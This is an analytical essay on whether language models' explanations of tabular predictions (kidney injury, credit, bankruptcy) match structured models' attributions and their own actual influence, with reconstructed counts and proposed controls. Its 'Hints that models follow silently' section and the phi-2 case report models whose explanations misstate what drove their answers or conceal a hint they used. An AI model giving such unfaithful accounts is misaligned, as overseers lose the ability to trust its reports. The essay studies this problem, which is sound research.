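Small models do not always repeat even the directions correctly. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) had phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, explain a structured model's credit decisions in prose. The prompt contained the four strongest drivers of each decision with their signs. They then checked whether the explanation named only supplied drivers, gave them the right directions and included the strongest one. They report a single case, an applicant with an income of $92,000 seeking to borrow the same amount for a venture. The structured model predicted a 94% probability of default, mostly because of the size of the loan. Phi-2 did not mention the loan's size and wrote that the applicant's age, income and purpose raised the risk. According to the attributions,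 all three lowered it, and age was not among the four supplied drivers.

One case can't establish a failure rate, but it suggests that Qwen's direction agreement of 0.999 was not automatic. The reply format probably helped Qwen, which only had to fill in a list, while phi-2 had to turn numbers into sentences. Pratama and Tseng think that phi-2's general associations about credit, such as the link between ventures and risk, overrode the attributions.

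"Copies" describes Qwen's replies better when the prompt also contained examples. The score then fell to 0.378, and the top-1 match rose to 0.820. Yet attributions also raised accuracy more with examples than without them.

### The super-additive claim

Dasula and colleagues call the combined effect of examples and attributions super-additive, because the disagreement score fell by more than the sum of the separate reductions. They give no confidence interval for the excess of 0.362. On a scale from 0 to 2, an excess of that size among 300 patients is probably not chance, but its meaning is less clear. The other measures help to locate it:

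| Change from zero-shot | Examples | Attributions | Sum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in disagreement score | 0.141 | 0.655 | 0.796 | 1.158 |
| Rise in overlap | 0.059 | 0.513 | 0.572 | 0.596 |
| Rise in top-1 match | −0.013 | 0.354 | 0.341 | 0.797 |
| Rise in direction agreement | −0.159 | 0.399 | 0.240 | 0.400 |

For overlap, the combined gain from attributions and examples is almost exactly the sum of their separate gains. Direction agreement was already at its ceiling with attributions alone, so examples could not raise it. The excess over the sum of the separate gains comes from the order of the features, especially which feature Qwen put first.

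Part of this follows from how the score works. When two lists share only one feature, the score must lie between 1.27 and 1.80, however well Qwen orders its list, but when they share all five it can lie anywhere from 0 to 2. If the examples taught Qwen to list features in order of importance, the score could hardly reflect this in the few-shot condition, where the lists had little in common, but it could once the attributions had filled Qwen's list with XGBoost's features. So the score would fall by more than the sum even if the examples only taught Qwen how to write out a ranked list. Any examples that included their own attributions and ranked replies would have shown Qwen how to do this.

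The excess remains when the effects are measured proportionally. Examples left 91% of the zero-shot score and attributions left 57%. Multiplying these predicts a score of 0.80 for the combination, far above the observed 0.378. The two interventions therefore seem to interact, which is hard to reconcile with the other half of the claim, that they are "orthogonal" and act on independent dimensions of the problem. If they were independent in that sense, their effects would probably add up. An excess suggests that the effect of one depends on the presence of the other.

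### Agreement when there is no list to copy

In the second half of their study, Geng and colleagues withheld the rankings. The three language models received a borrower's data and the structured model's predicted probability of default, and had to name the four features that contributed most to the prediction. Overlap is the number of shared features divided by four, and random guessing among the 24 features would give 0.167 on average.

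| | XGBoost, zero-shot | XGBoost, few-shot | Logistic regression, zero-shot | Logistic regression, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.214 | 0.383 | 0.199 | 0.515 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.233 | 0.321 | 0.064 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.102 | 0.204 | 0.067 | 0.182 |

Models that could reproduce a ranking without error did little better than chance, and sometimes worse, at working one out. When asked to rank all 24 features for XGBoost's predictions, GPT-4-turbo and Claude agreed with it on 22.8% and 24.2% of the top five, compared with 20.8% for guessing. All three models are at least a year old, and newer ones might do better. But a borrower's data and a probability may not contain enough information to reconstruct how a particular set of trees used the data.

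The examples helped more than in the kidney study, where each example gave only a patient's outcome. Geng and colleagues used two example loans, each with the structured model's top features written out. Some of the improvement may come from a different kind of copying, from the example loans to the new one, but they did not test for this.

Agreement also depends on whether one compares single cases or whole datasets. AlMarri and colleagues used SHAP values to rank features over an entire set of loans, for both the language models and LightGBM. Loan grade, annual income and interest rate ranked near the top for all the models. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), from the same group, found that the computed directions agreed only 50 to 60% of the time, little more than chance. These figures concern actual influence, but the same caution applies to stated importance. Two models can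 agree that income matters for loans in general and still disagree about how it affected the prediction for one applicant.

Studies that report an "alignment" score often define it in their own way. In *RaX-Crash*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) predicted injury severity in New York traffic collisions. For each collision, they checked whether the risk factors in a language model's explanation included the three features with the largest SHAP values in XGBoost. Llama 3.2 mentioned 67% of these features, and 57% of the factors it mentioned were among the three. The alignment score is the harmonic mean of these two percentages, which was 0.61 for Llama 3.2 and 0.55 for DeepSeek-R1.

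These scores are hard to compare with Qwen's scores without attributions, which look much worse. The prompts described each collision with a small set of features, such as the time of day, the number of pedestrians and the use of seat belts, so a model could name several of the top three by chance. Zhu and colleagues do not report the score for guessing. The same two models classified collisions with accuracies of only 0.594 and 0.496, compared with 0.783 for XGBoost. This resembles shallow adoption, where a model agrees well in words but predicts poorly, but the explanations seem to come from prompts that included XGBoost's probabilities, and the accuracies from prompts that did not.

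*Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* measures alignment as Jaccard overlap with the top three SHAP features. A single prompt scored 0.171. A four-step pipeline, which interpreted the data, applied clinical guidelines, considered possible diagnoses and then wrote a summary, scored 0.077. The study included only 14 intensive care patients, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.075 to 0.279 for the single prompt and 0.018 to 0.143 for the pipeline).

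The study also reports a "direction consistency" of 92.9% for the single prompt and 78.6% for the pipeline (13 and 11 of the 14 patients). This measures whether the explanation as a whole fits XGBoost's predicted risk, which is different from direction agreement in the kidney study. Because the prompt contained the predicted risk, a model could score well by repeating it, without judging any feature correctly.

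The pipeline's explanations agreed less with XGBoost but drew on clinical guidelines far more often, with a score of 0.762 against 0.143. Low agreement with a structured model does not make an explanation medically poor. Experts can also be the standard. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) scored explanations against criteria from doctors, psychologists and astronomers, and found that strong task performance did not guarantee a match with expert reasoning.

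### Predicting errors from disagreement

Dasula and colleagues also used the disagreement between Qwen's and XGBoost's reasons to estimate how likely each of Qwen's predictions is to be right, since Qwen might be wrong more often when the reasons differ. They trained another model, a *calibrator*, on seven inputs: the four agreement measures, each model's confidence, and the difference between the two confidences. Its estimate replaces Qwen's stated confidence. They tested two versions of the calibrator on the few-shot condition without attributions.

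| Estimate of whether Qwen is right | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's stated confidence | 0.254 | 0.533 |
| Logistic regression | 0.043 | 0.551 |
| XGBoost calibrator | 0.080 | 0.710 |

The AUROC of 0.710 is better evidence than the fall in calibration error from 0.254 to 0.080 that the XGBoost calibrator can tell reliable predictions from unreliable ones. Qwen was right for 68.3% of patients, so a program that output 0.683 for every patient would have a calibration error of about zero without identifying which predictions to trust. The logistic regression comes close to this, with the lowest calibration error and an AUROC barely above chance. The XGBoost calibrator correctly judged whether Qwen was right for 77% of patients, compared with 68% for always assuming that Qwen was right.

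A much simpler check, trusting Qwen only when its label matches XGBoost's, does better on the same patients. It is correct for 82% of the 300 patients (the 196 whom both models got right and the 51 whom only XGBoost got right) and has an AUROC of 0.75. It is correct exactly as often as XGBoost because it amounts to assuming that XGBoost is right. The calibrator's listed inputs do not include whether the labels matched.

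It is also unclear how much the agreement measures contribute to the calibrator, because Dasula and colleagues did not test it without them. XGBoost's confidence was another input, and Qwen's accuracy was highest in the middle band of that confidence. A tree model can learn a pattern that rises and then falls, but a logistic regression with the same inputs cannot, which might partly explain why only the tree version worked. The three confidence bands alone would give an AUROC of about 0.58, so they do not account for all of the calibrator's performance.

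The most serious difficulty arises when the prompt contains XGBoost's attributions, because Qwen can then agree by repeating them. Agreement between two models is evidence that a prediction is right only to the extent that they reached it separately. In the few-shot condition, Qwen had not seen the attributions, so when it named the same features, that could indicate something about the patient. When the prompt included them, direction agreement was 1.000 for every patient, so it could not help predict errors. The other three measures still varied, but largely with how closely Qwen had followed the attributions.

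In the zero-shot results, supplying attributions cut the disagreement score by more than 40% but hardly improved accuracy. A calibrator that had learned to treat low disagreement as a sign of reliability would therefore have rated Qwen as much more reliable, even though it was still close to guessing. Retraining the calibrator on replies to prompts with attributions might help if departures from the supplied list predict errors, but nobody has tested this.

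Dasula and colleagues recommend giving language models both examples and attributions, but the calibrator has not been tested under those conditions. A clinic could ask Qwen for its reasons before showing it XGBoost's, and measure disagreement on that first reply. But the calibrator would then estimate the reliability of Qwen's first prediction, and the clinic would want to act on the one Qwen makes after seeing XGBoost's reasons.

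## What counts as a changed prediction

Dasula and colleagues cite a three-point rise in accuracy as evidence of shallow adoption. That rise doesn't show how many labels changed or whether the supplied reasons changed them. Qwen might instead have responded to the verdict those reasons reveal, or to the longer prompt.

### Change and improvement

With only two possible labels, every flip either corrects a wrong answer or makes a right answer wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which concerns model upgrades, calls these positive and negative flips. With $b$ positive and $c$ negative flips among $n$ patients, accuracy changes by $(b-c)/n$, but the share of changed labels is $(b+c)/n$. A model could change 100 of 300 labels, with 50 positive and 50 negative flips, and keep the same accuracy.

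Engineers who compress a language model to make it cheaper to run usually check that its accuracy has held up. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that many individual answers change even when accuracy holds up, and proposed reporting these changes, called flips, as well. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Their accuracies differed by 0.58 points, but 9.1% of the problems were solved only by one version and 8.5% only by the other. Singh also collected 1,707 public comparisons between compressed models and their originals. Accuracy was identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

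Qwen's three-point gain on the kidney task could therefore reflect a handful of flips or a great many. The other published scores settle which.

### The counts behind the published scores

Dasula and colleagues do not report how many patients Qwen labelled as injured, so the counts below are reconstructed from their rounded scores.

Let $TP$ be the number of injuries a model correctly flags and $E$ its total number of errors, meaning false alarms plus missed injuries. Then

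$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+E},\qquad\text{so}\qquad TP=\frac{E\,F_1}{2\,(1-F_1)}.$$

In the zero-shot condition, Qwen's accuracy of 0.490 means that 147 of its 300 labels were correct, and its F1 of zero means that it flagged no injuries correctly. An AUROC computed from yes-or-no labels is the average of the share of injured patients the model flags and the share of uninjured patients it clears. Qwen's AUROC is 0.5 and it flagged no injured patients, so it must have cleared every uninjured one. It therefore answered "no injury" for all 300 patients, of whom 147 were uninjured and 153 were injured.

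With attributions added, an accuracy of 0.520 means 144 errors, and the formula gives $144\times0.133/(2\times0.867)=11.04$, so Qwen found 11 injuries. It missed the other 142, and the two remaining errors were false alarms. As a check, the average of 11/153 and 145/147 is 0.529, which is the published AUROC. The same steps give the remaining rows:

| | Patients flagged | Correctly | False alarms | Missed injuries | Correct labels |
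|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 153 | 147 |
| Zero-shot + attributions | 13 | 11 | 2 | 142 | 156 |
| Few-shot | 82 | 70 | 12 | 83 | 205 |
| Few-shot + attributions | 113 | 96 | 17 | 57 | 226 |
| XGBoost | 106 | 103 | 3 | 50 | 247 |

The AUROC check matches the published values for all four of Qwen's conditions. For XGBoost it gives 0.826 instead of the published 0.851, presumably because the published value was computed from XGBoost's graded scores.

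Zero-shot Qwen flagged no patients, so every patient it flagged under another prompt counts as a changed prediction. Attributions alone changed 13 of the 300 labels, 11 of them correctly. Examples alone changed 82, and the two together changed 113. The description of shallow adoption holds up on this point, because attributions alone changed few labels and the small gain was not the net result of many correct and incorrect changes.

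Some of the thirteen flips could be noise. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) sent a small Qwen model the same 3,380 questions in different orders, with random word choice switched off. Reordering alone changed whether about 1.7% of the answers were right, because rounding in the arithmetic depends on which requests the computer processes together. At that rate, about five of 300 patients' labels would flip. The rate is probably lower for the kidney task, because long mathematical derivations had the highest flip rates in Rane's tests and Qwen's label was a single digit. The direction of the flips also suggests more than noise, since thirteen coin tosses would split 11 to 2, or more unevenly, only about 2% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from roughly 0.7 to 5.3 points, so the attributions probably did improve the labels a little.

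They added 9 correct labels without examples and 21 with them. In the second comparison, Qwen flagged 26 more injured patients and 5 more uninjured ones, so at least 31 labels changed, but as many as 169 could have changed if the two prompts led it to flag largely different people. The uncertainty of the gain depends on this number. In Singh's formula, the standard deviation of a paired difference is about $\sqrt{p_d}$, where $p_d$ is the share of cases on which the two conditions differ. The seven-point gain would have a margin of error of 3.6 points with 31 changed labels and 8.5 points with 169. The lower figure seems more likely because the two prompts shared the same record and examples, but only the individual predictions could confirm it.

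### How far the labels could have moved

A flip count needs a benchmark, and the obvious one is a reader who adds up the signed contributions and adopts XGBoost's verdict. About half of XGBoost's training patients had an injury, so its base value was probably near zero, and a positive sum would usually mean that XGBoost predicted injury. Dasula and colleagues do not report how often the top five contributions alone give the right verdict, though they could easily compute it.

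If the attribution list always revealed XGBoost's prediction, a model that always followed XGBoost would have flagged 106 patients, 103 of them correctly. For the other 194 patients, zero-shot Qwen already agreed with XGBoost, so the attributions gave it no reason to change its label. The relevant denominator is therefore 106, not 300. Qwen switched to XGBoost's label for at most 13 of those 106 patients and kept the opposite label for at least 93.

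Measures of how people use AI advice have similar denominators. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) defines *relative AI reliance* as the share of cases in which a person ends up with the right answer, counting only cases where their first judgement was wrong and the advice was right. For Qwen without examples, it is at most 11 out of 103, or 11%. A companion measure, *relative self-reliance*, is the share of cases in which a person keeps a right answer despite wrong advice. Only three uninjured patients allow that test here, which is too few to be informative.

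Attributions helped Qwen much more when the prompt also contained examples. Few-shot Qwen disagreed with XGBoost about 60 patients, and XGBoost was right about 51 of them. Adopting XGBoost's verdict every time would have added 42 correct labels, and the attributions added 21, or half. Without examples, they added 9 out of a possible 100. The interaction between examples and attributions is clearer in these shares of the possible gain than in the raw accuracies. But Qwen may have learned from the examples either to use the reasons or to recognise and follow the verdict.

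### Label leakage

An explanation has label leakage if a reader can infer the explained model's prediction from it. The "label" here is XGBoost's prediction, not the patient's true outcome.

A shortened list can make the verdict look more certain than it is. For the invented patient of the opening section, the three largest contributions are all positive and sum to 1.7. Adding the base value of −0.4 gives 1.3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.79. The model's own probability was 0.71 because it included the two features that lowered the risk, which the list omits. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that this can happen with methods that explain the predicted class, because such methods may leave out evidence for the other classes. They also describe a discharge note in which a patient "denies chest pain". If the explanation omits "denies", a 55% chance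 of readmission might look like 80%.

A list of features can still leak the prediction when the signs are left out. In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024), a method leaks if knowing that it selected certain features changes the probability of a label, given those features' values. For example, if sodium appeared on XGBoost's list only when XGBoost predicted no injury, the word "sodium" would reveal the prediction, whatever the patient's sodium level. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) shows that methods trained to select important features can learn to encode predictions in this way, even with a single feature.

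Leakage does not make an explanation bad. People usually give away their answer when they explain it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that human explanations did so about 85% of the time in a dataset of commonsense questions and 97% of the time in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They wanted to know what an explanation contributes beyond the answer it reveals. In their test, a second model called a simulator tries to guess the first model's answer, once from the question alone and once with the explanation as well. For each case, let $d$ be 1 if only the guess with the explanation is right, −1 if only the guess without it is right, and 0 otherwise. They then divide the cases according to whether the simulator can guess the answer from the explanation alone, and average the two groups with equal weight:

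$$\mathrm{LAS}=\tfrac12\left(\bar d_{\text{leaking}}+\bar d_{\text{non-leaking}}\right).$$

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On the commonsense questions, one model's explanations let the simulator correctly guess 92.3% of its answers, and human explanations let it guess 90.1%. After adjustment, the model's explanations scored −1.3 points and the human explanations scored 14.7.

One could apply the same measure to the kidney task by asking Qwen to guess XGBoost's label, but nearly every list of signed contributions leaks that label. The exceptions would be lists whose contributions almost cancel. These would mostly belong to patients about whom XGBoost was unsure, and only 35 of the 300 patients were in its lowest confidence band. Half the score would depend on these few lists, so using all 2,000 test patients would help.

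A simpler safeguard is to test an explanation that contains only the verdict. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict a text classifier's output after seeing explained examples. They replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1" so that the models could not simply classify the text themselves. The most successful explanation was a baseline that just named the predicted class. It showed what each label stood for but nothing about how the classifier worked. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) also obtained high scores on explanation benchmarks with explanations built only from predicted labels.

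The reconstructed counts from the kidney study limit how much Qwen could have deferred to XGBoost. With examples and attributions, Qwen raised 17 false alarms and XGBoost only 3, so XGBoost had cleared at least 14 of the patients Qwen wrongly flagged. Qwen also missed at least 7 injuries that XGBoost found. The two must therefore have disagreed about at least 21 patients, so Qwen did not simply copy XGBoost's predictions. But they could have agreed on anywhere from 58% to 93% of patients, so Qwen could still have deferred to XGBoost often.

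Language models can follow verdicts given without reasons. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, gave Qwen3.5-27B multiple-choice questions that it almost never got wrong. Adding a note just before the answer that named a wrong option, with no argument for it, raised the error rate from about 1% to 22%. So if supplied attributions move a language model's labels towards the structured model's, that shift alone isn't evidence that the language model used the attributions as reasons.

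### Unchanged labels and shallow adoption

Three imaginary language models show why a flip count, high or low, is not enough. Each is given the invented patient, for whom XGBoost predicts injury, and lists the five supplied features as its own reasons.

One model had already predicted injury before it saw the attributions. Its label stayed the same and its stated reasons matched the attributions perfectly, which fits the wording of the shallow adoption definition. But the attributions supported the label it already had, so they gave it no reason to change. Counting such cases as shallow adoption would make the problem look worse when the two models agreed more often. Relative AI reliance excludes them, and one of the schemes tabulated in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) marks them "not applicable".

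Another model that predicted no injury might have good grounds for doubting XGBoost, perhaps because XGBoost learned from the patients of a very different hospital. If it acknowledges the five features, raises its probability of injury from 0.30 to 0.42 and keeps its label, it is using weak evidence sensibly. This isn't shallow adoption, provided that stronger evidence would change the label, but one patient can't show whether it would. People also tend to give advice less weight than their own judgement, according to *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025). Doubting XGBoost is harder to justify for Qwen, since XGBoost's predictions of injury were right 103 times out of 106. But Dasula and colleagues do not mention telling Qwen how accurate XGBoost was, so it may have had no way to know that the evidence deserved more weight.

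The last model adds up the contributions, adopts XGBoost's prediction, then gives reasons that played no part in its decision. Because its labels change a great deal, this is deference rather than shallow adoption. On all 300 patients, it would match XGBoost's accuracy of 0.823 and agree perfectly with XGBoost's attributions, so it would look better than any of Qwen's four conditions. Nothing in the published table would distinguish it from a model that had understood the evidence.

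A model shows shallow adoption only if it repeats another model's reasons but its predictions hardly change across many patients. For these patients, the attributions must point away from the model's initial prediction and be strong enough to deserve some weight. Judged by its labels, zero-shot Qwen meets these conditions, but it is unknown whether its underlying probabilities changed.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

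Altering the supplied list could show whether a model uses the reasons, follows the verdict, or only repeats the words. The table gives the expected results for cases where the original attributions could change the patient's label.

| Prompt | Uses the reasons | Follows the verdict | Repeats the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions removed | Keeps much of the gain | Loses much of the gain | Label unchanged |
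| List from a patient with the opposite verdict | Label still fits this patient's record | Label follows the other patient's verdict | Repeats the wrong list, label unchanged |
| Signs reversed | Questions or resists implausible directions | Label reverses | Repeats reversed directions, label unchanged |
| Verdict alone | Gains less than from the attributions | Gains as much | Label unchanged |

Removing the directions reduces the leak but doesn't eliminate it, because "high urea" suggests a raised risk even without a plus sign. A list from another patient may also contradict the record, for instance by calling urea high when it is normal, and a model might reject the list for that reason alone. Supplying only feature names and signs would avoid the contradiction. *When Derived Measurements Mislead* (2026) used evidence from a different patient as a control in another clinical task, keeping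 the case and the rest of the prompt the same.

Reversed signs are the hardest to interpret. A model with medical knowledge should reject the claim that high urea lowers the risk of kidney injury, and may keep its label for that reason. A model that only repeats words would also keep its label. The stated directions help distinguish the two, since only the second model would be expected to repeat the reversed signs without flagging them as wrong.

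Another prompt should add irrelevant text of the same length, because any addition can change a model's output. Ni included such a condition, and Lukassen and colleagues used a placebo explanation to separate the effect of the content from the effect of extra text. Running the original prompt twice would show how many labels change by chance.

Recording probabilities as well as labels would be the most useful change. A label flips only when the evidence moves the model past the point where both answers are equally likely. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measures the distance to that point as a *margin*, the difference between the log-probabilities of the two leading answers. If Qwen gives a patient a 0.05 probability of injury, the margin in favour of "no injury" is about 2.9. Attributions that raise the probability to 0.40 reduce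 the margin to 0.4, but the label stays the same even though the estimated risk is eight times higher. For another patient, a rise from 0.48 to 0.52 flips the label.

*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small decision models, reports an "answer shift" to capture changes in probability that don't flip the answer. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the answers. With two labels, that is the size of the change in the probability of injury. In Felicio's tests on 802 compressed or otherwise altered models, the average shift over many next-word choices was close to the share of choices that flipped, with a median ratio of 1.05. This doesn't imply that 13 flips among 300 patients mean an average shift of about four percentage points. Compression pushed close decisions towards and away from the boundary about equally often, whereas attributions push towards one verdict.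 Also, a model that answers "no injury" for all 300 patients may be far from the boundary for most of them.

Researchers can read these probabilities directly from an open model such as Qwen, as Gupta and colleagues did with Mistral in their hospital predictions. If the attributions raised Qwen's probability of injury mainly for the patients XGBoost flagged, Qwen was responding to the attributions, and the response didn't show in its labels because its threshold was badly placed. If the probabilities hardly moved, that would be much stronger evidence of shallow adoption than the 13 flips are.

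## Stated importance and actual influence

Even a full record of Qwen's probabilities would not show why they changed. If the attributions raised Qwen's predicted probability of injury for a patient, high urea might have had more influence on the prediction, or Qwen might have copied XGBoost's prediction without using urea at all. Qwen's list of five features could look the same in both cases, because it gives only stated importance, and nobody measured actual influence.

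*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reports what influenced the output. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) contrast it with plausibility, noting that a fluent explanation can convince an analyst and still name features that the model didn't rely on. A faithful explanation can also accompany a wrong answer. For example, if a model judges a sick patient healthy because the patient is young, an explanation that cites age is still faithful.

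Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, checked whether DeepSeek-R1's explanations mentioned the words that mattered most to simple linear text classifiers, but warns that this overlap does not measure faithfulness to DeepSeek-R1's own process. When Patil deleted the words that supported the linear classifier's prediction, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on news articles was 84.8%, only slightly below the 85.4% it reached with random words deleted. The feature overlap in the kidney study does not measure faithfulness either.

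### Mention and use

An explanation can go wrong in two ways:

| | Influenced the output | Did not influence the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Mentioned** | Faithful mention | Mention without use |
| **Not mentioned** | Use without mention | Faithful omission |

Shallow adoption occurs when a model repeats another model's reasons without using them in its own prediction. The opposite failure, in which a model follows a hint but does not mention it in its reasoning, is better known.

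In the zero-shot setting, where the prompt contained no attributions, Qwen answered "no injury" for every patient, so no difference between patients, in urea or anything else, changed its label. It still named five features as the most important for each patient. At most, those features could have changed the probability of its answer, which nobody recorded.

Supplying attributions complicates the table, because urea then appears twice in the prompt, once in the patient's record and once in XGBoost's list. If Qwen based its answer on XGBoost's verdict, which the list reveals, that would be use without mention, because the reply had no field for reporting it.

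### Hints that models follow silently

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint towards a wrong answer. One hint cited a Stanford professor, and another was a statement that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as used if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that added text. Young then used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint.

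It did so in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not clearly related to model size. Models acknowledged an answer key obtained without authorisation 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9% of the time, and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5% of the time.

These rates depend heavily on the judge. A second method, which searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other models, gave rates of 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor hint. The results probably differ because the keyword search accepted any mention of a professor, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model can mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds. An earlier study by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young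 got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and attributes the difference partly to using more explicit hints and a broader criterion.

In Young's tests, keyword searches found the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The kidney study's reply format did not allow reasoning text before the label, so the study kept only final answers, where the models in Young's tests acknowledged hints less often.

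### Computing what influenced a language model

Researchers who measure actual influence have to decide what counts as removing a feature. AlMarri and colleagues replaced the missing features with values from five typical cases. Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026), in *TabSHAP*, left them out of the prompt. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on rows written as "age:50 workclass:private", and explained each prediction in four steps:

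1. Take the ten likeliest next tokens, add up the probabilities of those that stand for the same class, such as "Yes" and "yes", and rescale the totals to sum to 1.
2. Delete whole fields, name and value together, since deleting only the "5" in "age:50" would leave a person aged 0. Delete each field once on its own, then delete random groups, using up to 800 prompts per row.
3. Measure how similar each new set of class probabilities is to the original.
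4. Score each feature by the average similarity over the prompts that include it, minus the average over the prompts that leave it out.

If $P_{\text{full}}$ is the original distribution and $P_S$ the one produced by the features in $S$, then

$$v(S)=1-\frac{\mathrm{JSD}(P_{\text{full}}\,\|\,P_S)}{\ln 2},\qquad \phi_j=\operatorname{mean}_{S\ni j}v(S)-\operatorname{mean}_{S\not\ni j}v(S).$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and $\ln 2$ for distributions that do not overlap. The result approximates a Shapley value but does not use the exact Shapley weights.

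Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.60 probability of injury. If deleting urea lowers this to 0.30, the similarity is 0.93. If deleting sodium raises it to 0.90, the similarity is 0.91. The two scores are nearly equal even though urea raised the predicted risk and sodium lowered it, so TabSHAP cannot be used to check whether a model correctly states the direction of each feature's effect.

The method's last step is a more serious problem for studying shallow adoption. It shifts the scores so that the lowest is zero and rescales them to sum to 1. A model that barely responds to any feature would therefore have the same total score as one that responds strongly to several. Anyone applying the method to Qwen would need the scores from before the rescaling.

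Chaudhary and colleagues tested their rankings by deleting features from most to least important and tracking the probability of the model's original prediction. On a census income dataset and a heart disease dataset, that probability fell faster with TabSHAP's order than with a random order or the order of XGBoost's SHAP values. The test somewhat favours TabSHAP, because it deletes fields the same way TabSHAP does to produce its ranking. Still, XGBoost's attributions were a worse guide to the language model's predictions than the language model's own attributions. On the income data, the two rankings correlated at about 0.65. The language model gave more weight to occupation and education, while XGBoost gave more to numerical features such as weekly working hours. The study covered only one fine-tuned model and tables with 13 or 14 features.

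### Self-descriptions of financial features

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* compares such computed influence with four small open models' answers about features. The three tasks were to predict bankruptcies of Polish companies, repayment of loans, and expiry of financial workers' licences in Hong Kong. For each numerical feature, the researchers prompted the models to state whether its impact would be positive, neutral or negative. They then computed SHAP values for 250 cases per task and checked whether higher feature values went with higher or lower SHAP values, counting correlations between −0.1 and 0.1 as neutral.

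Added up over the three tasks, these are the numbers of features, out of 47, for which the stated and computed directions matched:

| | Answer only | Answer with a brief reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21 | 21 |
| Mistral-7B | 14 | 16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11 | 14 |

Random answers would match about 16 times. Qwen 2.5 7B, the model in the kidney study, did slightly worse than that.

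The researchers think the self-descriptions follow "lexical priors", meaning the ordinary associations of words like "cash", "profit" and "liabilities" in the feature names. They suggest replacing the names with codes to reduce the effect but did not try it. Their prompt may have encouraged such answers. It described no particular company and asked what impact the feature would have on the classification task, so a model could answer with a general belief about bankruptcy without reporting on its own predictions. The word "positive" is also ambiguous. The positive class was bankruptcy, but a model might call high profits positive because they are good for the company. In both bankruptcy examples that the researchers plotted, one from Qwen and one from Mistral, the model called a feature positive although higher values lowered the predicted risk. The low agreement is therefore weaker evidence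 about the models' self-knowledge than it appears.

The loan study by AlMarri and colleagues has a cleaner example. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5 7B all described a high debt-to-income ratio as counting against repayment. The SHAP values for Llama and Qwen matched this description, but a high ratio raised Gemma's estimated chance of repayment. For the loan's sub-grade, a finer credit rating, all three models' descriptions matched the direction of their SHAP values. Qwen's SHAP values were small. Its most influential feature, loan grade, had an importance of 0.025, compared with 0.079 for Gemma, and most other features in the comparison scored 0.006 or less.

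The influence of each feature on predictions also differed between the language models and LightGBM. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.04 for bankruptcies, 0.15 for loans and −0.19 for licences. The licence figure is weak evidence because Qwen and Llama predicted licence expiry worse than chance. But if Qwen and XGBoost differ as much on kidney patients, a feature list copied from XGBoost would misdescribe Qwen, unless the list itself changed what Qwen relied on.

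### Rankings over whole datasets

Li, Xu and Li (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, tested nine models on 15 datasets, giving each model a professional role such as oncologist or credit analyst. The model predicted the missing labels in a table and then ranked the features by importance. Li and colleagues deleted one feature at a time from every row and measured the loss of accuracy, which gave them a second ranking. They took a third from the data, based on how much each feature reveals about the true outcome. These are some of the rank correlations:

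| Dataset and model | Stated ranking and model's reliance | Stated ranking and data |
|---|---|---|
| Income, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Income, GPT-4.1-mini | −0.02 | 0.24 |
| Diabetes, GPT-4.1-mini | −0.10 | 0.91 |
| Diabetes, Qwen3-8B | −0.43 | 0.86 |
| Diabetes, DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 0.95 | −0.29 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models "explain like statisticians", naming the features that correlate with the outcome rather than those that drive their own predictions. GPT-4.1-mini fits this description well on the diabetes data, where its ranking is a good summary of the dataset but gives almost no information about the model's own behaviour. DeepSeek-Llama-8B did the opposite on the same data, so the pattern is a tendency at most.

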